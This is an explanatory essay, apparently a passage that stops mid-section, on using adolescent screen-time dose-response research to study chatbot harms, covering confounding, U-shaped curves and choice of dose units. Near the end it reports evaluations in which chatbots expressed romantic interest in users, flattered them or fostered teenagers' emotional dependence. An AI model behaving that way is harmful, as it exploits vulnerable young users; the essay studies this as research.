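# Using Screen-Time and Social-Media Dose-Response Research to Measure Harm from Prolonged Adolescent Chatbot Use

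## What a dose-response study is and why it is proposed for chatbots

A dose-response study estimates how an outcome changes as people get more of something, such as cigarettes, a drug or hours of television. The amount is the dose, measured in whatever unit the researchers choose. The dose-response curve shows the average level or risk of the outcome at each dose. Epidemiologists have spent more than a decade trying to estimate such curves for adolescents' use of screens and social media, and some researchers now want to apply the lessons to AI chatbots. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini help with homework, information and sometimes personal talk. Companies market companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, for friendship, romance or role-play.

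If one 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day and another does so for three hours, how much more harm, if any, should we expect for the second? The answer needs to be a number, which could be zero, or negative if the chatbot helps.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are all made up. They describe 4,000 adolescents, 1,000 at each of four levels of daily use, who all fill in the same depression questionnaire.

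| Daily chatbot use | Adolescents | High depression score | Risk | Odds ratio (against no use) | Lonely adolescents in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 1.11 | 240 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 1.47 | 360 |
| 3 hours | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2.25 | 600 |

Setting aside the last column for now, the risk rises at every step, and plotting the four risks against minutes gives a crude dose-response curve. We can also use them to answer the question about the two 15-year-olds, at least on average, since nine more adolescents in every hundred have a high score at three hours than at ten minutes.

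The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, so they are 200/800 = 0.25 at three hours and 100/900 = 0.11 with no use. The odds ratio is therefore 2.25, although the risk has only doubled, from 10% to 20%. An odds ratio above 1 always overstates the increase in risk, and it does so more when the outcome is common. *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (University of Florida, 2026) covers a study of nearly 100,000 young adults (not adolescents). Those who asked AI tools about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety, which is an odds ratio of 1.52. If 20% of the other young adults screened positive (an assumed figure), about 28% of the AI users would. Their risk would be roughly 38% higher, which is still a large increase but smaller than 52%.

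A gradient counts as evidence of causation mostly because it rules out some of the simpler alternative explanations. If chatbot users differed from non-users only in owning a phone, for example, the risk should jump between no use and 10 minutes of use and then stay flat. In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill included the gradient in his list of nine things to consider before calling an association causal. He gave the example of smoking, where deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill thought this added a great deal to the fact that smokers died of it more often.

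To explain the last column, suppose that 30% of lonely adolescents and 5% of the others have a high depression score, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The three-hour group contains 600 lonely adolescents, of whom 180 score high, and 400 others, of whom 20 do, for a total of 200. In the group with no use, the total is 60 + 40 = 100. The same calculation gives the figures in the middle rows. So the entire table can arise even if the chatbot has no effect, as long as lonelier adolescents use it more.

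Loneliness is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the amount of use and the outcome, and so can create or hide an association. The gradient did not rule out confounding, because loneliness also rose with use. Reverse causation, in which the outcome causes the use, can produce a misleading gradient too. For example, a depressed teenager who can't sleep might talk to a chatbot half the night, and a more depressed one might talk for longer.

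How well a study can deal with these problems depends on its design. A cross-sectional study measures use and symptoms once, at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. A cohort study follows the same people over time, which helps establish the order of events, but loneliness could still explain both heavy use and symptoms. A randomised trial assigns doses by chance, so lonely participants are spread about evenly across the groups and loneliness can no longer explain the difference between them. However, few ethics boards would let a researcher assign 14-year-olds to three hours of chatbot use a day for a year.

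### A real gradient

A real table similar to the invented one already exists. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children's online safety, covered 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among daily AI users, 54% said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users, and 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Comparing daily users with the last group gives an odds ratio of about 2.4.

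Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. Whether a 0.6-point gap is large depends on how much children's scores vary, which researchers measure with the standard deviation (SD). Expressing gaps in SDs also lets researchers compare effects across studies that used different scales. If the SD of these happiness scores were 1.5 points, again an assumed figure, the gap would be 0.4 SD.

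The loneliness figures should not be read as a dose-response curve for chatbots, because the dose is how often children use any AI. That includes the summaries at the top of search results, which more children had seen (75%) than had used a chatbot (67%). A child who glances at one summary a day and a child who spends every evening with a companion chatbot both count as daily users. Teenagers were also more likely to use AI daily than 9- to 12-year-olds (29% compared with 17%), so if loneliness also changes with age, some of the gradient is due to age.

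The same survey also contains a gradient that suggests the reverse, that children turn to chatbots because they are lonely. When asked whom they would go to first to discuss feelings or personal problems, 3% of children who were hardly ever lonely chose an AI chatbot, compared with 7% of those lonely some of the time and 14% of those who were often lonely. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot establish which causes the other or rule out other factors behind both.

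Other surveys have the same limitation. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or students already in distress turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects both, based on preliminary data.

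### How many adolescents use chatbots, and for what

Most American adolescents have used a chatbot, and national surveys give fairly similar figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Common Sense Media's survey the following March put the figure at 67% for ages 9 to 17 and 77% for ages 16 and 17.

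The newest figures come from a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children, published in October 2026, which asked only about AI use in free time. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI in their free time, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. More than a third of 9-year-olds had used it, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Children who had used AI the day before reported about an hour of use, though device logs show far lower daily use for most children. Even an hour is small beside the eight hours a day that a typical teenager spends on screen entertainment, which matters when attributing a teenager's low mood to AI use.

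The Jed Foundation's *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 90% of 5,500 students having used a chatbot. The data came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled with the foundation, not from a random national sample, so the 90% describes those schools.

Adolescents mostly use chatbots to look things up, do schoolwork and have fun. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used them to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 89% used AI for entertainment, 85% used it for schoolwork, and 57% had asked it about their health or body.

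The surveys give different figures for personal use, the kind of chatbot use that most worries people. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children surveyed, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of the JED students used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

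The three estimates of the share are 12%, 32% and nearly two-thirds. Some of the difference may be real growth over a few months, and some comes from JED's choice of schools, but the wording of the questions probably matters a great deal. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin his grades is using it while stressed, but he might not call that emotional support. Researchers doing a dose-response study have to decide whether such use qualifies before they can count anything.

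### Learning from social media, or starting afresh

The main proposal for how to do this research comes from a group centred on the Oxford Internet Institute. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best way to build good evidence on AI and young people is to identify what went wrong in research on social media and deal with it in advance. The paper is a Personal View in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, so it argues about method and has no new data on chatbots. To support its argument, it appraises 25 of the most influential recent reviews of technology and young people's mental health. One of these, on social media and LGBTQIA+ youth, had attracted a great deal of attention online. Of the 26 studies it covered, 15 used only qualitative methods such as interviews, which cannot produce a dose-response curve.

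The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact* lists the main complaints about social-media research. Findings were inconsistent, and few studies followed people over time or used designs that could show cause. Many people treated social media as an isolated cause of poor mental health, ignoring the different ways adolescents use it and the confounders that shape both their use and their mood. For AI, the Oxford researchers want causal designs, carefully chosen exposures and outcomes, and no starting assumption that AI is a problem. Andrew Przybylski, one of the group, warns that without this, "in ten years we could be back to square one".

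This advice complicates the simplest kind of dose-response study, which plots depression against total minutes of use. If homework help and late-night confiding have different effects, a curve for total minutes averages the two, and the average may not describe anyone. The advice not to presume harm also matters in practice, because a study that measures only harms cannot find a dose at which chatbots do some good.

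Other reviewers largely agree with this diagnosis of social-media research. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, an October 2026 review of the past five years of studies, concludes that weak methods still limit robust causal claims. Yet it also calls certain platform features inherently harmful by design, with risks for every user. This is a very strong causal claim of the kind that Mansfield and colleagues want AI researchers to avoid.

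Research on adolescents and AI has barely begun. Hopelab, an organisation that works on young people's well-being, commissioned a review of every peer-reviewed study of adolescent AI use published from 2020 to 2025. Maheux and the other reviewers found 82. Less than 15% of these, at most a dozen, dealt with mental health, and none looked at effects on the developing brain. Researchers also used different definitions and tools, so nobody could combine their results, a problem social-media research has had too. Rapid change makes this worse, and one researcher described their own work as "already outdated and still under review".

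A more hopeful view is that chatbots are easier to study than social media. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that social-media records are hard to share because one user's data always involves other users who haven't consented, whereas a chatbot conversation involves only one person. Many chatbots also let users export their logs, so a teenager could donate them to researchers without the company's help. Masiello co-founded a firm that works on policy strategy for several AI companies. Those companies would presumably prefer more research to the bans on minors' access that some advocates have suggested, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

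Much of Masiello's argument holds. A complete transcript shows a researcher how long every conversation lasted and what it was about, which is far more than any screen-time questionnaire has provided. But Masiello overstates the privacy point, since teenagers who confide in a chatbot will often write about friends and parents. Exported logs also cover only one account, so they can miss some of a teenager's use. NPR's report quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini, and in Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of young AI users had used AI on a school computer or tablet. The teenagers who agree to hand over their conversations will not be typical either, and those with the most troubling conversations may well be the least willing.

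The problem in the last column of the invented table remains even with better records. With a perfect log, a researcher would know exactly what dose a lonely teenager took, but not how that teenager would have felt without it. To find that out, chance or something close to it has to determine who gets the dose. Masiello has a stronger point here. An experimental social network is useless to participants unless their friends join too, whereas a researcher can give an experimental chatbot to one teenager at a time.

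## What the curves for screens and social media show

Most of the existing curves come from questionnaires in which adolescents report their hours of use and their mood in the same sitting. Confounding or reverse causation could therefore explain any of them. The curves can still show the shape and size of the association, but researchers disagree about both.

### The Goldilocks study

Przybylski and Weinstein (2017), in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, analysed questionnaires from 120,115 English 15-year-olds. They suspected that a moderate amount of screen time is best, because adolescents with too little miss out on what their friends are doing and too much leaves less time for other things. Most earlier researchers had assumed that every extra hour does some harm by taking the place of exercise, reading or seeing friends.

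The 15-year-olds answered 14 questions about their happiness, life satisfaction and functioning, which gave a well-being score from 14 to 70 (mean 47.5, SD 9.55). They also reported how long they spent each day watching films and TV, playing games, using computers and using smartphones, separately for weekdays and weekends, which gave eight curves. Przybylski and Weinstein had also planned to analyse total screen time, but they dropped it because a fifth of the sample had weekday totals above 12 hours, presumably from often using two screens at once.

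A straight line can't rise and then fall, so they added a squared term to the equation:

W = b₀ + b₁h + b₂h²

Here W is the predicted well-being score, h is hours per day, and b₀ is the predicted score at zero hours. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, well-being rises at first, but h² grows faster than h, so the curve eventually turns down. Its slope is b₁ + 2b₂h, which reaches zero at the peak, where h = −b₁/(2b₂). If the vertical axis shows depression instead of well-being, the curve is U-shaped.

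For smartphones on weekdays, b₁ was 0.23 and b₂ was −0.06, after adjustment for sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. The peak is therefore at 0.23/0.12 = 1.92 hours (about 1 hour 55 minutes). The published figure is 1 hour 57 minutes, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Compared with zero hours, the predicted score is only 0.2 points higher at the peak and 1.3 points (0.14 SD) lower at seven hours. The other weekday peaks were at 1 hour 40 minutes for games, 3 hours 41 minutes for films and TV, and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. At weekends, all four peaks fell between 3 hours 35 minutes and 4 hours 50 minutes.

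A parabola has to turn somewhere, even if the data only level off, so Przybylski and Weinstein also fitted separate straight lines below and above each peak. As use increased, well-being fell above the peak in all eight cases. Below the peak, it rose in three cases, stayed flat in four, and fell slightly in one (smartphones at weekends). Most of these curves therefore look more like a plateau followed by a decline than like a hill. This is much better evidence that moderate use does no visible harm than that abstaining is harmful.

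A parabola is also symmetrical, so if it declines slowly over many hours, it must also rise slowly before the peak. For weekday smartphone use, the separate straight line below the peak rises by 0.80 points per hour, several times as steeply as the parabola.

The locations of the peaks also depend on which background variables are controlled for. Before any adjustment, the coefficients for weekday gaming were 3.56 and −0.33, which puts the peak at about 5 hours 24 minutes. Adjusting for a few background variables moved it to 1 hour 40 minutes. Boys played far more than girls, so if boys also reported higher well-being, much of the apparent benefit of gaming would have been a difference between the sexes. For weekday smartphones, both unadjusted coefficients were negative, so the fitted curve had no peak and declined from the first minute. A parent who concluded from this study that two hours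 of phone use is fine would be relying on the choice of control variables.

All of these associations were small. Above the peaks, the average effect was 0.18 SD, and extra screen time accounted for 1% or less of the differences in well-being. Eating breakfast regularly (0.54 SD) and sleeping regularly (0.58 SD) had associations about three times as large.

### Two pooled curves that disagree near zero

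The meta-analysis *Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents* (Liu, Kamper-DeMarco and colleagues, 2022) pooled 26 studies with 55,340 participants. Those who spent more time on social media had about 1.6 times the comparison groups' odds of depression. The association was stronger in girls (an odds ratio of 1.72) than in boys (1.20).

Only five of the 26 studies went into the dose-response curve. The curve showed no sign of a U shape, and the odds of depression rose by 13% for each extra hour a day. The line is straight only on a logarithmic scale, because each extra hour multiplies the odds by 1.13 instead of adding a fixed amount.

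An earlier meta-analysis with the same lead author covered television, computers and video games together and did find a U-shaped curve, but it was based on only four studies. The table compares the two, with the social-media column calculated from the 13% figure.

| Hours per day | Odds ratio, total screen time (2016 meta-analysis) | Odds ratio, social media (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
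| 1 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| 5 (or more, for total screen time) | 1.80 | 1.84 |

The two curves nearly agree at five hours, but at one hour, one shows 12% lower odds of depression and the other shows 13% higher odds. This may be because an hour of television differs from an hour of Instagram. But the comparison groups in the older meta-analysis, which had little or no screen time, ranged from 8,102 adolescents down to 69, and a group of 69 unusual teenagers can substantially distort the curve at low levels of screen time.

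The way a study groups participants can also hide a U. *Association between discretionary screen time and depressive symptoms in Chinese adolescents* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that depressive symptoms rose steadily with screen time, with no U, among 4,706 pupils in one Chinese city. Its lowest group was "less than an hour a day", which mixes non-users with light users, so the study could not have detected a U whose lowest point was below an hour. The odds ratio for four or more hours fell from 4.47 to 2.47 after adjustment for background and lifestyle, and to 1.69 after further adjustment for body mass index, anxiety and insomnia. The last adjustment may remove too much, because screens could cause insomnia, which could cause depression. Xu and colleagues therefore treat it as a sensitivity analysis.

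Splitting screen time by activity can also change the shape of the curve. *Time Spent on Social Media Applications in Relation to Depressive Symptoms*, a study of young adults rather than adolescents, reports a J-shaped curve for total social-media use but no clear evidence of a bend for messaging apps or content apps when analyzed separately. *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* tested the Goldilocks idea across several screen activities and found little support for it in any of them.

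### The Australian U-shape and the problem of non-users

The largest recent study to find a U-shaped curve appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2026. Ben Singh and colleagues used school surveys of 100,991 Australian pupils in grades 4 to 12 and sorted them into three groups by time spent on social media after school. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) reports that in grades 7 to 9, girls in the highest group had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being compared with moderate users, and boys had 2.25 times the odds. In grades 10 to 12, non-users also had higher odds of low well-being than moderate users, with odds ratios of 1.79 for girls and 3.00 for boys.

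Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* describes "moderate" use as up to 12.5 hours a week. The survey covered only weekdays between 3 pm and 6 pm, as Association of Health Care Journalists' *How much social media is ‘OK’ for kids?* reports. The limit is therefore 12.5 out of a possible 15 hours, rather than a bit under two hours a day. A girl who spent two of the three hours on TikTok every afternoon, and then the whole evening as well, would count as a moderate user. Pupils in the highest group were on social media for practically the entire afternoon, every school day.

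Three groups are too few to locate the lowest point of the U, because the middle group covers anything between one minute and 12 hours a week. Singh and colleagues had up to several years of data per pupil, but they compared each year's use with the same year's well-being, so the study is less longitudinal than it sounds.

Non-users may do worse than light users because they miss out by not being on social media, but the two groups can also differ for reasons unrelated to screens. Suppose, in another invented example, that social media has no effect on anyone, and that 30% of adolescents with a serious illness or trouble at home are depressed, compared with 10% of the rest. If 30 out of every 100 non-users have a serious illness or trouble at home, 16 of the 100 will be depressed (9 + 7). If only 5 out of every 100 light users do, 11 of the 100 will be depressed. The curve then falls between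 no use and light use, and a little social media appears to protect against depression.

Some evidence suggests that non-users differ in ways like this. *The mediating role of social media disorder* cites a study in which non-active users had lower life satisfaction and less peer support than active users. Brown (2026), in *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens?*, adds that teenagers with existing mental health problems may avoid social media, and that very strict parents could affect both use and well-being. Brown also notes that much of the data dates from the pandemic, a particularly bad time to be offline.

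In the Australian data, not using social media was linked to lower well-being only among older students. In grades 4 to 6, girls who used none had the highest well-being, and boys who used none did about as well as moderate users. Among the oldest boys, non-users did worse than heavy users. Adelaide University plausibly explains this by saying that younger children can meet their social needs offline, whereas older ones need social media to reach their peers. But non-use is ordinary at 10 and has become unusual by 17, and unusual groups are more likely to include people with other problems. Non-users would look worse with age under either explanation, so the age pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

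### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher has many choices to make, such as which activities to combine, where to draw the group boundaries and what to adjust for. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the data can, even without meaning to, arrive at the answer they expected. Specification-curve analysis shows the answers that other choices would have given.

Orben's *Improving Transparency* illustrates specification curve analysis with a published paper that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed the method, analysed the data in 1,728 reasonable ways. Most of the results pointed in the same direction as the original paper, but few were statistically significant, and together they looked much as they would be expected to if names made no difference.

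In a 2019 paper, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied the method to adolescents and technology, using three large surveys from the US and the UK with a total of 355,358 participants. The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with the US Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, which involves the fewest choices of the three.

1. List the defensible choices. The survey has five questions on sadness and suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and a researcher could use any one of them or combine any set of them, which gives 31 outcome measures. There are three measures of technology use (electronic devices, TV, or the average of the two), two ways of coding the answers, and the option to include control variables or leave them out. That makes 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 analyses.
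2. Run all 372. Each one gives a standardised coefficient, β, which is the change in well-being, in SDs, that goes with one extra SD of technology use.
3. Sort the coefficients from lowest to highest and plot them, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. The median summarises the whole set, and the marks reveal which choices matter.
4. Check the set against chance. Orben and Przybylski created artificial data in which technology use and well-being had no association, drew 500 samples from it, and ran the analyses again on each sample. If the real median is further from zero than almost all of the 500 artificial ones, chance is a poor explanation.

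The British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, has so many questions about well-being that the first step produced about 604 million possible analyses. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of them.

The median β was −0.035 and −0.005 in the two American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. The association was negative but tiny, and it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. If you predicted each adolescent's well-being from their technology use, your squared errors would be at most 0.4% smaller than if you guessed the average for everyone. The figure became famous, partly because of the title of the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019).

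"At most" refers to the overall medians for technology of all kinds. For social media alone, the British data gave a median β of −0.056 and a median share of 0.9%, more than twice as much. The results also varied a great deal with the choices made in the analysis. In the British survey, the median β was −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. It was −0.046 when adolescents rated their own well-being and practically zero when their parents rated it.

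These differences are more informative than the overall median, which treats all 20,004 analyses as equally good. The association nearly vanishes if the control variables belong in the analysis, and is about twice the median if they don't. Specification-curve analysis shows how much the result depends on including the controls, but not whether they should be included.

### Small effects or doubled risks

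*Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) argues that Orben and Przybylski made the association look much smaller than it is. Jean Twenge and her co-author Jonathan Haidt are the best-known proponents of the view that smartphones and social media have damaged adolescents' mental health. The paper responds to a different study by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries, but most of its objections apply here as well.

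They say that a straight-line correlation hides a curve in which only heavy use is harmful. Combining social media with television weakens the association for social media, and combining girls with boys weakens it for girls. When they plotted the British data by hours of use, about twice as many heavy social media users as light users had clinically relevant depressive symptoms, and the pattern was clearest among girls. In an Irish survey, 12.0% of adolescents with heavy weekday screen use had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users.

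The claims that heavy users have twice the risk and that screens explain about 1% of the variation are closer than they sound, as converting correlations into risks shows. Assume that use and depression scores both follow a bell curve, and that the top 10% of scores count as depressed. Let a light user be 1 SD below average in use and a heavy user 2 SDs above it. With a correlation of r, the average depression score rises by r SDs for each SD of use, and use explains r² of the variation. Each group's risk is the share of its bell curve that lies above the cut-off.

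| Correlation | Variation explained | Light users depressed | Heavy users depressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 12.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 2.25% | 7.4% | 16.0% | 2.2 |

The last row uses a figure from the sceptics' side. Orben, in *Discussion*, reports correlations between self-reported technology use and well-being ranging from −0.15 to 0.01. The strongest of these leaves almost 98% of the variation unexplained, but it is still compatible with a doubled risk for heavy users.

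The ratio matters to the parents of a girl who spends seven hours a day on Instagram, but the variation is more useful for explaining why so many adolescents are depressed. In the last row, only about 2% of adolescents use social media at least as much as the heavy user, and they make up roughly 40 of every 1,000 depressed adolescents. Heavy use can't explain depression in the other 960, though lighter use may have a weaker effect.

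Twenge and colleagues are right that a small share of variation doesn't show that heavy use is safe. Orben's conclusion that the effects are "probably too small to warrant policy change" doesn't follow from the 0.4% alone. If heavy use caused the risk to double, it would be worth acting on even if few adolescents were affected. But a doubled risk among heavy users isn't evidence that heavy use is the cause, since depressed teenagers may spend more time online. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's claims, makes this argument and, like Orben and Przybylski, regards the associations as small and inconsistent. A review of earlier reviews, *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health*, also calls the findings highly inconsistent between studies.

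The conversion can't resolve the dispute about control variables. Orben and Przybylski adjusted for closeness to parents, parental distress and negative attitudes to school, among other things. Twenge and colleagues object that these may be results of heavy use. If a girl's use of social media leads to constant rows with her parents, and the rows make her miserable, adjusting for closeness to her parents would remove part of the harm the researcher wants to measure. But if a bad relationship with her parents came first, and it made her miserable and drove her online, failing to adjust for it would attribute to social media some of the harm caused by the relationship. Twenge and colleagues add that the questions on attitudes to school include one on how often the child feels unhappy there, so adjusting for them is close to adjusting well-being for itself.

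Cohort studies could help settle which came first, but they disagree too. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a paper on a Melbourne cohort, reports that about six more adolescents per 100 had high depressive symptoms one year after heavier use, whereas Brown describes a large British study that found no link between use and later symptoms.

### What carries over to chatbots

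Researchers studying adolescent chatbot use can adopt most of these methods. A squared term or a more flexible curve takes almost no extra work to fit, and fitting separate lines on either side of the turning point is a useful check on the curve. Specification-curve analysis should be even more useful for chatbots, because there are no settled measures yet and researchers therefore have more choices to make. Reporting both the risk in each group and the share of variation explained would also avoid repeating the argument over whether the effect is "tiny" or the risk is "double".

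Researchers will need to put non-users in their own group and should ask them why they don't use chatbots. About a third of American teenagers in the Pew survey had not used one, and many of them are probably ordinary teenagers. If chatbots become as universal as phones, the remaining non-users will be a smaller and less typical group. A dip could then appear near the left end of the curve from one survey to the next, even if the effects of chatbots on people had not changed.

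The hour thresholds from this research should not be applied to chatbots. In the English data, the turning point ranged from under two hours to almost five depending on the activity and the day, and changing the control variables moved the one for gaming by nearly four hours. There is no reason to expect a chatbot's turning point to match any of these. Since most children seem to use AI for well under two hours a day, a two-hour limit taken from smartphone research would place nearly all adolescent chatbot users in the safe range before anyone had studied them.

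## Deciding what counts as a dose of chatbot use

Nearly every dose-response curve for screens and social media measures dose in hours. Chatbot logs give researchers more units to choose from, and the choice matters because two units can rank the same adolescents in opposite orders.

### Three adolescents, one hour a day each

Ana, Ben and Chloe are invented 15-year-olds who each use a chatbot for 420 minutes a week, an average of 60 minutes a day. Ana asks short homework questions throughout the day. Ben role-plays with a companion chatbot from 11 pm to midnight every night, always in the same saved conversation. Chloe uses ChatGPT only on Saturday nights, when she talks to it about her life from 8 pm to 3 am.

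| Unit | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Messages sent per week | 140 | 840 | 420 |
| Longest session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| Use after 11 pm, per week | None | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Tenure (time since starting to use a chatbot) | 30 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| Share of conversation that is personal | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Chatbot's warmth and flattery (0 to 10) | 2 | 9 | 5 |

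Ana has the longest tenure but ranks last on every other unit on which the three differ. Ben ranks highest on messages, night-time use and flattery, and Chloe on longest session and personal conversation. A study that recorded only daily minutes would treat them as identical. If chatbots harmed only people like Chloe, the study would average that harm over everyone with a 60-minute dose and report a small effect.

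### What each unit would track

Minutes per day are a good measure for harms that come from displacement, because an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of something else regardless of what the chatbot says. Minutes also allow a comparison with a decade of screen-time research. But it isn't always clear which minutes to count, since a student may leave the chatbot open for half an hour while working through a problem on paper.

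Frequency of use is an even cruder measure. In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) surveyed 3,283 Chinese university students and found no association between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms or life satisfaction. But the question covered only use for study and work, so we can learn something from the result about Ana but very little about Ben or Chloe.

Counting messages is better for measuring harms caused by what the chatbot says, because every reply is another chance to mislead, flatter or comfort. Companies already log exact message counts, but "ok" and a pasted 2,000-word essay each count as one message. The choice of unit also affects how common a problem looks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, but only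 0.03% of messages do.

Recording each teenager's longest session would pick up harms from absorption, such as a night without sleep or hours of going over the same grievance. It would identify Chloe's long Saturday sessions, which her weekly average obscures, but not Ben's heavy use, because his sessions never exceed an hour. Ben returns to the same conversation every night, so after two months it contains about 7,200 of his messages, far more than any of Chloe's. Researchers should therefore record conversation length, in messages, separately from session length. They also need a rule for when a session ends, because measured session length will depend on whether they use a five-minute or a 30-minute gap.

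Night-time use is the obvious unit for harm through lost sleep. Sleeping regularly had one of the strongest associations with well-being in Przybylski and Weinstein's English data, so even a modest effect on sleep could matter. But a record of chatbot use at 11:30 doesn't show whether a teenager would otherwise have been asleep or watching videos, so a study that uses this unit also needs data on bedtimes.

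Tenure fits slow changes, such as growing attachment or a habit of asking the chatbot before asking a friend. It doesn't measure intensity, which is why Ana scores highest. It is also subject to selection bias, because adolescents who had a bad experience in the first month may have quit. The remaining long-term users would then look healthier than a random group would after using a chatbot for the same time.

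The share of conversation that is personal is the measure closest to what worries most people, that a chatbot will replace friends, parents or a therapist. There is some evidence that this measure distinguishes users who differ in mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of young adults in which using AI for social and emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning and exploration was associated with less.

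A share alone is a poor measure of dose, however, because 90% of five minutes is less than 10% of an hour. Minutes or messages of personal conversation would be better, but it is hard to decide what is personal in a role-play like Ben's. If his character tells the chatbot's character that nobody at school likes him, Ben may be describing his own life or making up a story.

### The strength of the chatbot's behaviour

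All the units so far describe what the adolescent does. The chatbot's behaviour also varies, so an hour with one product can be a very different exposure from an hour with another.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often many models showed certain behaviours when replying to the same real conversation histories. Rates of relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, varied widely between models, from 7.1% for GPT-5.4 mini to 53.4% for a version of Grok 4.20. The histories came from people who had suffered delusions, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

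The best comparison of how chatbots respond to adolescents is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated adolescents. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played a 13- to 17-year-old in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. A second model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.4%. Adding an instruction that said the user was a teenager and gave safety guidance cut the average failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%.

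That instruction changes every user's dose at once without changing how long anyone uses the chatbot. This is a strong argument for treating the chatbot's behaviour as a dose, because it is the one unit a company sets directly. Researchers can also assign it randomly, as Kirk and colleagues did in a trial that varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot's behaviour was.

Outside a trial, the dose a teenager receives depends partly on what the teenager does. Mock and colleagues copied each conversation at the point where the chatbot suggested outside help, then continued one copy with the teenager accepting and another with the teenager declining. Without the added instruction, declining raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points. Teenagers with nobody to turn to may decline more often, and so receive a stronger dose because they were already isolated. Recording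 the product, its version and whether a teen mode was on avoids part of this problem, although teenagers still choose their product.

If researchers pick one of the seven units after seeing the results, their finding can depend on that choice, which is the problem specification-curve analysis exposes. They would be safer naming the harm first, picking the unit that fits it, and publishing the choice before looking at the data. Few would then choose total minutes to study emotional dependence, because that unit fits the harm poorly.

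### Why a long session is not simply more of the same

Everyone who watches the same hour of television sees the same content. A feed such as TikTok's adapts to each viewer by choosing the next clip, but the viewer can't change what is in it. A chatbot generates each reply in response to the user's message, and the earlier conversation also influences what it writes.

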